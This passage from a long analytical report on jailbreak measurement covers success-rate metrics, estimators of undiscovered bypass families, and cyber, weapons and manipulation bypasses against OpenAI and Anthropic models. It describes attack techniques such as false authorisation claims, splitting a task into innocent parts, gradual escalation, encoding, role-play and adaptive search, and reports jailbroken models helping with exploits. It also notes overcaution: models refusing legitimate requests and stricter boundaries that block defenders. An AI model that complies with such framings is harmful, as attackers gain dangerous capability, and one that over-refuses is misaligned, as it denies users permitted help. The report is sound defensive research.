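The first rate is the most useful for estimating an attacker's costs. The second measures what one persistent attacker can do. The last comes closest to the worst case, in which a request counts as unsafe if anyone can get an answer to it. Hagendorff and colleagues' 97.14% was a worst-case rate.

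A reader cannot convert the success rate for one number of attempts into the rate for another without knowing how the successes are distributed across requests. If each independent attempt on request *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected success rate after *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ over all requests. Extra attempts raise this average much less when the successes are concentrated on a few requests than when they are spread evenly.

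Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if both measurements are valid and the quantities they estimate are worth comparing. They liken comparing rates that were measured differently to a medical trial that measures survival after two years with a new treatment and after three years with the old one. A larger sample would not make that comparison fair. Published rates should come with the number of attempts, the rule for combining them, the requests used and the judge's error rates.

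### Which bypasses are the same

None of these rates measures how many different weaknesses a team has found. A jailbreak campaign needs to count these separately, as *MobileCybench* (2026) does for software. In that test, AI agents look for flaws in mobile apps. It reports 77 test configurations that triggered a flaw but only 19 distinct flaws, so counting configurations would have made the number of flaws look about four times as large.

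Jailbreaks are harder to group because there is no line of faulty code to identify. Wording is a poor guide. In the library example, the letters to an aunt and to a former colleague are worded differently, but both work because the assistant stops following its rule when it writes in character. Grouping by technique is better, and grouping by repair is probably the most useful to a developer. If one repair stops both letters but not a question asked in Welsh, the letters belong to one family and the question to another. But a crude repair, such as refusing to write any letters, could stop attempts that have little in common, so grouping by repair still requires judgement.

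Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 techniques, of which 23 can carry a harmful request on their own. A variant is a complete attack with all its details fixed. An expert's 500 variants included 385 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, but grouping them by the technique that carries the request would give at most 23 families. The expert's variants also tended to work best where random combinations did, and the researchers concluded that the expert had made attacks on the same weak points more effective rather than finding new weak points. The count of 385 therefore measures how easily someone could find a working attack, not how many repairs xAI, Grok's developer, would need to make.

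Duplicates are still worth keeping in the log, partly because they can distort later training. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of security flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, separates original reports from later duplicates and treats a duplicate from a different person as an independent rediscovery. If several teams find the same jailbreak separately, an outsider may well find it too. Repeated finds are also needed to estimate what nobody has found yet.

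### Estimating the unfound from families seen once

The first estimate, called Good–Turing, is the chance that the next confirmed bypass will belong to a new family. It is calculated by dividing the number of families seen only once by the total number of confirmed bypasses. If a campaign produces 200 confirmed bypasses in 40 families, and 12 of those families appear only once, the estimate is 12 ÷ 200 = 6%. When a search keeps finding families that appear only once, it has probably missed others.

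Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply this method to software defects. They call the result a cautious upper bound because some defects that are not rare still appear only once by chance. The bound holds only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true average was 27.7%, but the estimate reached or exceeded the true value in only 53% of samples.

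A guarantee for a single campaign is much weaker. A formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) limits the error, with probability at least 1 − *γ*, to

1/*N* + 2.42 √(ln(4/*γ*)/*N*)

where *N* is the number of independent finds. For 200 finds and 95% confidence, this is about 36 percentage points, so the guarantee for the example is only that the true chance is below about 42%. The typical error is much smaller, but a team that wanted a guaranteed margin of five points would need more than 10,000 finds.

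The method assumes that the finds are independent draws from an unchanging source. A swarm that copies its early successes breaks this assumption and makes the estimate too low, because the copies add to the total but are less likely to reveal new families. Mistakes in grouping or judging can make it too high, because a false success often looks like a family that has appeared once.

The estimate also applies only to the search that produced the finds. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make this point about software, where an automated tool's chance of finding a new defect can be very different from a user's. A result of 6% for a team of agents is therefore weak evidence about a human attacker with other ideas, and it does not measure how many families remain or how dangerous they are.

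### Estimating the unfound from two teams' overlap

Capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates the number of families directly. Suppose team A finds 20 families and team B finds 15 without seeing A's results, and 10 families are on both lists. B has found half of A's families. If B finds half of all families, its 15 imply a total of 30. The calculation is

total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

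where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the overlap. The teams have found 25 families between them, so about five remain. Chapman's version, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1, is less biased for small numbers and gives 29.5.

Researchers have used this method in software inspections for decades. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which a first team finds flaws and leaves them in place to see whether a second team finds them too. This works only while the software stays the same. For a deployed model, it would also mean delaying repairs, unless the second team works on an unrepaired copy.

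The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent and that every family is about equally easy to find. Two teams running the same model will tend to find the same easy families and miss the same difficult ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Teams that divide the work between them will have too little overlap, and the estimate will be too high.

False finds also raise the estimate, because they make the lists longer but seldom appear on both. If each team in the example also had five false families, the estimate would rise from 30 to 50. Ecologists have the same problem when errors in genetic samples add nonexistent animals to the count. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) applies the method to links in a computer-checked mathematical proof. It shows that if one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the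 true total divided by the other list's precision (the share of its entries that are real). If only a third of those entries were real, the estimate would be three times the true total.

Anthropic's search for software flaws, described earlier, is a rough real example. The swarm found about 133 flaws in the core code and the separate agents found 21, including 12 that the swarm also found. This implies a total of about 230 flaws, of which the two methods together had found 142. Because the overlap is so small, the total could be anywhere from about 170 to 390 from chance alone. The two methods also chose where to search in different ways, so the flaws were not all equally easy for both to find.

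*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects using the method in fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. It argues that testers often cannot tell whether two crashes have the same cause, and that the results are not independent. Both objections apply at least as strongly to jailbreaks. Once people have checked the finds and how they are grouped, an estimate that many families remain is still a good reason to keep searching. A low estimate is much weaker evidence that the search is nearly complete, because teams with the same blind spots would also produce one.

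## Bypasses found for cyberattack requests

Bypasses are especially hard to judge in cybersecurity because the same reply can be useful or harmful depending on who receives it. An engineer checking whether a server is vulnerable and a criminal trying to break into it may ask a model the same question, and a correct answer helps both.

### Why attack and defence look alike

There is no clear line between finding a flaw and exploiting it. ExploitBench, one of the tests OpenAI used to measure GPT-5.6's skills, illustrates this. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives credit at five levels. The model first reaches the faulty code, then makes the program misbehave or crash, gains limited control over V8's memory, gains control over the memory of the whole process, and finally runs commands of its own choosing. Attackers go through these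 levels in the same order, but defenders also need to reach the early levels to confirm a bug report, and they often want to reach the later ones to decide how urgent a repair is.

OpenAI's policy therefore depends largely on the circumstances. The model can read the code, but it usually cannot check who owns a server or whether the owner has agreed to a test.

The results for OpenAI's monitor fit this explanation. OpenAI also measured recall from prompts alone and from replies alone, which was 87.7% and 89.7% in biology, and 74.9% and 79.8% in cybersecurity. The overall recall given earlier is about five points higher than recall from replies alone in biology, but less than one point higher in cybersecurity. When the monitor misses a cyber case in the reply, it seems to nearly always miss it in the prompt too, as one would expect if neither text shows what the work is for. Part of the difference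 between the two fields may come from the choice of cases.

### Why developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks

OpenAI built its cyber threat model for GPT-5.6 around three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw that lets malicious code spread by itself through widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar break-in at international banks. An attacker would need more than one reply from a model to cause any of them. OpenAI therefore argues, as described earlier, that the attacker's costs would grow exponentially if each turn needed its own jailbreak.

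Whether they would depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and a new jailbreak for each step works 90% of the time. An attacker who can simply retry a failed step needs about 56 attempts on average, which is 50 ÷ 0.9. But if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, for example because OpenAI closes the account and the work is lost, the attacker needs 50 successes in a row. The average number of attempts is then

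(1 − 0.9⁵⁰) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9⁵⁰) ≈ 1,930

For an attack of 100 steps, the first figure rises to 111 and the second to about 376,000. The exponential growth therefore comes more from bans and lost work than from refusals alone, because an attacker can often retry a refused request with little effort.

An attacker could avoid most of this work with a universal jailbreak, which they find once and use for every step. OpenAI accepts that any model of this kind will probably have some, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. GPT-5.6 did not fully meet that aim, because testers from the UK AI Security Institute, who had grey-box access, often developed universal cyber jailbreaks within hours.

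### False claims of authorisation

The simplest bypasses misrepresent who is asking or why. The user presents a break-in as a test that the owner has approved, or as an exercise on a practice system. The model cannot check with the owner, so it has to accept the claim, reject it or look for signs that it is false.

Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's setting for verified defenders, partly moves this decision out of the conversation. OpenAI reports that it raised GPT-6 Astra's completion rate from 2.4% under ordinary safeguards to 92% on tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit, and from 7.4% to 76.9% on tasks that involved testing a system's defences by attacking it. An unverified user therefore gains much less by claiming to be a defender, but real defenders who have not been verified also lose nearly all of this help. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set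 of arbitrary cyber requests.

This arrangement makes the account more valuable to an attacker. A verified tester can also misuse it without lying about who they are, by using the model to test a system without its owner's consent. OpenAI considers work outside an approved scope to be one of the risks with trusted users.

### Harmful work in innocent-looking parts

The technique mentioned earlier of dividing a harmful project into acceptable parts requires no false claim. In the library example, a reader could ask on different days whether each character appears in the sequel. No answer names the murderer, but a character who doesn't appear may well be the murderer, since the murderer could be in prison by then.

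Training the model to refuse more reliably does little against a project split across conversations, because no single part calls for a refusal. The developer has to recognise the project from several conversations together. For Astra, OpenAI gave its monitors more of that context for high-risk users. It also trained a stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. OpenAI says this boundary blocks most of the dual-use cyber work the model normally allows.

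Both measures depend on first identifying an account as risky. A user who divides the work carefully enough may never look risky, and a security researcher who asks blunt questions may get the stricter version. The measures are probably more useful against people who have already made several clumsy attempts than against patient attackers.

### Gradual escalation in long agent tasks

In a long task, an attacker can start with permitted work, such as reproducing a crash, and make each new instruction go only slightly further than the last. By the time the agent reaches prohibited work, its record contains many steps that look like ordinary debugging. The model has access to the whole sequence, which it wouldn't if the attacker had spread the project over several accounts, so training can at least teach it to detect where the work is heading.

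OpenAI has added simulated agent tasks to its safety training, some of them based on real cyber-related traffic. These tasks teach the model to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful replies. OpenAI also tests its models against attackers that read each response and change their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the *n* attempts allowed.

GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its recent predecessors on an earlier version of this test. Astra did better than both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, although OpenAI had kept these attackers out of its training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes Astra as significantly more robust than Sol over longer sequences of actions. The test covers subjects besides cybersecurity, so it does not show how much of the improvement applies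 to a long hacking task.

### The automated campaign against GPT-5.6

OpenAI measures its search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which took more than 700,000 GPU-hours, in A100 equivalents. The unit converts time on different chips into time on an A100, an older Nvidia chip for AI work. A thousand A100s would need about 29 days to do as much. OpenAI names three broad approaches:

- Optimisation-based search repeatedly changes a candidate attack to improve its score, as the algorithms in *Claudini* do.
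- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model, as described earlier.
- Test-time search spends computing power during the attack itself, typically by trying many candidates and developing the most promising.

OpenAI gives one total for all three approaches, which does not show which one found the most for its cost. It also does not say whether the attackers shared their results. The campaign is good evidence that large automated searches find serious weaknesses, but not that coordinated teams find more than separate attackers.

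OpenAI then tested the campaign's best jailbreak on CyberGym, where agents try to reproduce known flaws in real software. A task counted as a success only if the attacker solved it, which could take hundreds of tool calls, so a single compliant reply was not enough.

| Condition | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
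| With the jailbreak and the original safeguards | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak and the repaired safeguards | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak hardly affected the model's performance. By the formula given earlier, the jailbreak tax was 0.7%, far below the average loss in Anthropic's agentic test. An attacker needs only one good jailbreak, and OpenAI's search found one, so a developer cannot count on a jailbreak to make the model worse at hacking.

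The safeguards did far more, stopping about 88% of the tasks that the jailbreak would otherwise have solved. The length of the tasks probably helped, because each tool call gave the safeguards another opportunity to intervene. In a task with 200 calls, a 1% chance of stopping the task at each call would be enough to produce roughly that result if the chances were independent. They probably aren't, for the reason given earlier.

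A success rate of 10.0% is still serious for an attacker who can choose among many flaws and needs only one working exploit. If each task had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten would have about a 65% chance of solving at least one.

### What a result of 0% means

OpenAI used the 10.0% result to guide its repairs, and the same jailbreak then succeeded on none of the tasks. This is good evidence that the repairs stop that attack on that kind of task. The uncertainty from chance is fairly small. If all *n* independent trials fail, the true success rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence, so 300 failed trials would put it below about 1%.

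A larger problem is that OpenAI already knew about this jailbreak when it repaired the safeguards. The repaired safeguards may block it but still fail against a slightly altered version, or against an attack that the campaign never found. OpenAI could measure the first risk by testing many variations of the jailbreak. To measure the second, it would have to search the repaired system again with a similar budget and see how long it took to find another successful attack.

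The published figures cover only the best jailbreak. They don't include how many distinct jailbreaks were found or how often each appeared, so an outsider cannot use the methods described earlier to estimate how many remain. The UK institute expected further testing to find jailbreaks similar to those it had reported, and OpenAI planned to continue its automated search after launch.

The 0% result is also hard to interpret without a figure for how often the safeguards block legitimate work. A developer could reach 0% on this test by blocking almost all exploit development, which would make the model much less useful to defenders.

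### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a jailbreak test that used a fixed set of prompts and left out the surrounding safeguards. OpenAI also ran the test on the smaller GPT-6 models.

| Model | Cyber jailbreak prompts refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
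| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |

The share of prompts that worked fell from 41.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% against Astra, far more than chance would explain. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older models, because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat them. To check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. The published rates combine the two halves, so they do not show how much better Astra did on the familiar half.

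Luna did better than the larger GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

Cybersecurity was Astra's weakest category in this test. In the other four, which covered biology and violence, it refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol had done better on cybersecurity than in any other category. Prompt difficulty may vary between categories, but the pattern fits the idea that robustness training works less well when permitted and prohibited requests are as similar as they are in cybersecurity.

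OpenAI then tested Astra with its outer safeguards. Neither cyber jailbreaks from earlier testing nor systematic variations on established attacks produced qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. The 0% result for GPT-5.6 lacked this evidence about variations. However, searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

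OpenAI estimates that one part of this work used 200,000 GPU-hours. This counts only the computing used by the model under attack, so it isn't comparable with the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6. The internal attackers could also see Astra's reasoning and the safeguard policies. Four private testing organisations with grey-box access found no jailbreak that both unlocked prohibited behaviour and left the model capable enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. They may have found less because they could see less, because they did less work or because the criteria were stricter.

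### A rarer bypass that is worth more

Astra is also much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, so an attacker gains more from each bypass. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. If Astra's bypasses were a fifth as common as Sol's but each did five times as much damage, the expected harm would be the same.

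For AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK institute disabled the cyber safeguards and used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, broke through in all 12 runs. Because the safeguards were off, an ordinary user of the public product should not expect the same help, but someone with a universal jailbreak that also got past the monitors might get nearly as much.

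Robustness gains in one version may not carry over to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, whose commentary on GPT-5.6 appeared earlier under the name thezvi, summarises OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and reports that jailbreak resistance had declined. OpenAI responded by adjusting both GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz says partly mitigated the problem. Astra's 91.5% therefore applies to the September model and may be too high for its successor.

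### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only days after launching them. According to ChatAI's *Anthropic Shuts Down New AI Models After U.S. Government Imposes Restrictions* (2026), the US government contacted the company on 12 June after identifying a way around the restrictions in Fable 5. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, although the reported jailbreak concerned only Fable 5.

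The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic could not easily separate its users by nationality. It disabled both models for all customers the same day, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

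*US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) reports that the government was concerned that hostile users could jailbreak the models. Anthropic said the order followed a warning about one reported jailbreak that could get past safeguards against misuse. According to ChatAI, the company had at first limited access to Mythos to selected government agencies and technology professionals because the model could find security flaws.

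A jailbreak can work and still add little to what an attacker could already do. It would add almost nothing if it only got Fable 5 to explain a flaw that any older model would explain without a jailbreak. But it might also let an unskilled user run a long attack that no other available model could manage. To distinguish these cases, an assessor would need to measure how many complete tasks the model solved with the jailbreak and with its safeguards on, then compare the result with that of other models on the market. OpenAI's CyberGym test measures this for GPT-5.6 but doesn't include the comparison with other models.

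If susceptibility to jailbreaking were enough by itself to justify withdrawing a model, the same reason could apply to every leading developer, since OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind. The case for acting quickly is stronger when a model is far ahead of its competitors at hacking, because even one working bypass could then give attackers help they cannot get elsewhere, and the developer cannot take back what they have already learned. But a complete shutdown also takes the model away from people using it to find and repair flaws. An order based on nationality is also poorly suited to the problem, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

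The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to tell Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the decision came after Anthropic had added more safeguards. In a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

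## Bypasses found for weapons and manipulation requests

Few people have a legitimate reason to ask for help with a biological weapon, so developers can block such requests more strictly than requests about cybersecurity. Phishing and other manipulation are much harder to block because nearly everyone has a reason to ask for a persuasive email. Developers have also put far more work into safeguards for some of these subjects than for others. Both differences affect how easily testers find a bypass.

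### Why chemical and biological requests have their own classifiers

The extra protection is there mainly because of the scale of the possible harm. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 covers novices who get help making and releasing a known biological or chemical agent, and experts who get help modifying a biological one. Trained refusal alone may not stop an attacker who has had time to search for a bypass.

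A separate classifier is also easier to change than the model it protects. A developer can retrain it after a new attack, or make it stricter about one subject without making the model more cautious about everything else.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such design. Anthropic wrote a constitution, a list of principles for which content to allow or block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then helped generate many questions and answers, covering both allowed and blocked content, and Anthropic added translations and versions written in the style of known jailbreaks. It trained two classifiers on these examples, one to check the user's messages and one to check the model's replies.

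OpenAI is also preparing for models that could help an expert develop a new kind of biological threat. It wrote four such scenarios, shared them with trusted outsiders, and then developed six test tasks. When red-teamers attempted the tasks, the safeguards flagged 93.5% of the key prompts, which OpenAI describes as an early result.

### What testers found in 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single jailbreak to make the protected model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run.

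Anthropic then built a lighter version of the classifiers and tried 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts on Claude with and without them. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and compute use rose by 23.7%.

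In February 2025, Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. The most successful approaches encoded the text, used role-play, replaced revealing words with harmless ones or injected instructions.

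The participants had an advantage over real attackers, because they got automatic feedback on whether each answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to find that out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have responded to the first successful attacks.

### The 2026 successor

Classifiers that check the question and the answer separately can miss an answer that is harmful only in the context of the question. Suppose a reader asks the library assistant to refer to each character in a novel as a type of cake, and then asks who the murderer is. The reply, "the sponge", looks harmless to a classifier that checks only the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers got past Anthropic's earlier system with disguised answers, and with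 questions broken into pieces and scattered through harmless text. So they replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the question as the model writes.

This worked better but took 50% more compute to run, so they divided the work into two stages. In the final version, a small activation classifier checks every exchange using almost no extra compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system combines the two scores, which helps because the classifiers' mistakes tend to overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

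The researchers paid people to attack each version, again with eight target questions about weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it produced answers to at least six of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | High-risk jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
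| Separate question and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| First two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no jailbreak that reached the required level of detail on all eight questions. The only high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final version used about a fortieth as much computing power as the single classifier.

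The low refusal rate and cost are better established than the gain in security, because a rate estimated from one find is very uncertain. If the final version were no harder to break than the oldest system in the table, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The campaigns also differed, because Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions partway through the series.

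Paid volunteers may also miss jailbreaks that specialists can find. No volunteer found one that worked on all eight questions against the first two-stage version, but expert testers outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against classifiers of this kind.

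A jailbroken model may still give good answers. Across the Claude models that Zhu and colleagues tested, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 12.0% on a biology test that relies mostly on recall and 21.8% on a science test that requires more reasoning.

Other tests use a lower standard of success and produce much higher rates. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers obtained information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. Those rates are not comparable with Anthropic's results, because Anthropic's bounty hunters had to get detailed answers to several difficult questions with the same jailbreak.

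### Explosives and conventional weapons

AI models have less dedicated protection against requests about explosives and guns. Anthropic's classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's two-tier monitor covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A question about making explosives might trigger a chemistry filter, but otherwise protection depends more on the model's refusals and on general enforcement against abusive accounts.

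There is also less reward for finding these bypasses. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounties that list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content but not explosives.

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI provide the best direct comparison. In July 2026, they estimated how much an attacker with their tools would spend on model use to find a universal jailbreak in each subject. They assumed the attacker would try random combinations of known techniques, screen each one cheaply and fully test only the promising ones.

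| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

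"Over $14,200" means that the team found no universal jailbreak and was 95% confident that finding one, if one exists, would cost at least that much. Explosives were poorly protected on Grok and Gemini, but so were most other subjects. Claude and GPT resisted jailbreaks for explosives as well as those for biology, even though explosives have less dedicated protection, perhaps because general robustness training also covers them. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, so a search that adapts to the target's replies might still find a difference between the two subjects.

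Explosives requests are also harder to judge. The experts who reviewed Timm and colleagues' test requests disagreed more often about chemistry and explosives than about the other subjects. The same materials and procedures have legitimate uses in industry, teaching and safety work, so a request's purpose is harder to infer when it isn't stated.

There are already reports of real misuse. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* mentions Cambridge research that found that the terrorist group Boko Haram uses language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives, and that its cells train one another in jailbreaking. Timm and colleagues cite reports of people who used models to plan bombings and mass shootings. Biology deserves priority if developers rank subjects by the worst possible outcome, but the case is less clear if they rank by how soon someone is likely to get hurt.

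If one model refuses a request, an attacker can also try another. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that the safeguards built into DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, were brittle when tested with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of the same model to write many of the harmful requests for their tests.

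There is even less evidence about guns, which are not among Timm and colleagues' five subjects. They use a gun as an example of the requests they excluded from their more technical set of questions. Someone who wants a gun to attack a crowd can leave out the purpose and ask an ordinary question about how to get one.

### Why manipulation is hard to judge and block

Manipulation has the same problem to a greater degree. Suppose someone asks a model for a polite email telling library members that they owe a small fine and can pay it through a link. The same wording could be a routine notice from the library or a phishing email from a stranger who links to a fake payment page. The harm from fraud, disinformation and targeted persuasion also depends largely on whether the claims are true, who the sender pretends to be and how many people receive the message.

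A judge that sees only the conversation cannot check most of this. For a weapons request, it can compare the reply with a list of technical details that would help an attacker. No such list exists for an email, because its usefulness to a fraudster depends on whether people believe it, so the judge has to rely heavily on the purpose stated in the request. An attacker can leave the purpose out, and a model that then writes the email has not broken any rule. The success rate for phishing requests therefore measures how often a model helps people whose purpose is apparent, and may not reflect how much help a careful fraudster can get.

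Blocking is difficult for the same reason. A content classifier strict enough to stop the false notice would also stop the real one, along with much marketing, fundraising and political campaigning. Better evidence often comes from comparing messages, for example when one account writes the same notice in the names of 50 different libraries. Account-level monitoring can detect such patterns, but a fraudster who needs only one good template may never create a pattern to detect. Trusted access also helps little, because a developer cannot verify everyone who wants to write persuasively.

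### The study of 7,826 harmful requests

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories to attack three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The requests covered several kinds of manipulation and other harms, but none of the categories covers chemical or biological weapons, so the results can't be used to compare those directly with manipulation.

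The attackers were open models with their refusals removed and had black-box access. Two of the four attack methods, TAP and PAIR, revise their prompts based on the target's replies. The third, PAP, rewrites a request once, using a persuasive technique such as an appeal to authority. The fourth, H4RM3L, applies six fixed disguises, such as encoding the text or putting the request into a role-play.

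A fast automated scorer picked out apparent successes, and a panel of five models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek then judged each one. Franco counted a reply as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five rated it harmful. The judges varied greatly in strictness, with Google's confirming 20.0% of the replies it reviewed and OpenAI's 66.5%. Most of the confirmed jailbreaks were replies that every judge except Google's rated harmful.

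| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, adaptive tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR, adaptive revision (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| PAP, one persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| H4RM3L, fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Adaptive search succeeded far more often than fixed disguises. Part of the gap comes from how Franco counts attempts, because one TAP attempt can include perhaps two dozen messages to the target, while each fixed disguise counts as a separate attempt. But the gap is still large when counted by request. Against Opus 4.8, TAP succeeded on 8.5% of requests, while the disguises produced 80 successes, covering at most 1% of requests.

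Attacks often succeeded without a long search. Roughly half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, and PAP, which used no feedback, did nearly as well as TAP against Fable 5.1. A plausible reason for asking seems to matter more than persistence against Fable 5.1.

The next table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded in each category. It combines the results for TAP and PAP, the only two methods that Franco ran in full against all three models.

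| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal and economic | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Ethical and social | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Decisions and cognition | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Content and culture | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Safety and physical harm | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Intellectual property | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
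| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Privacy and data | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| All requests | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

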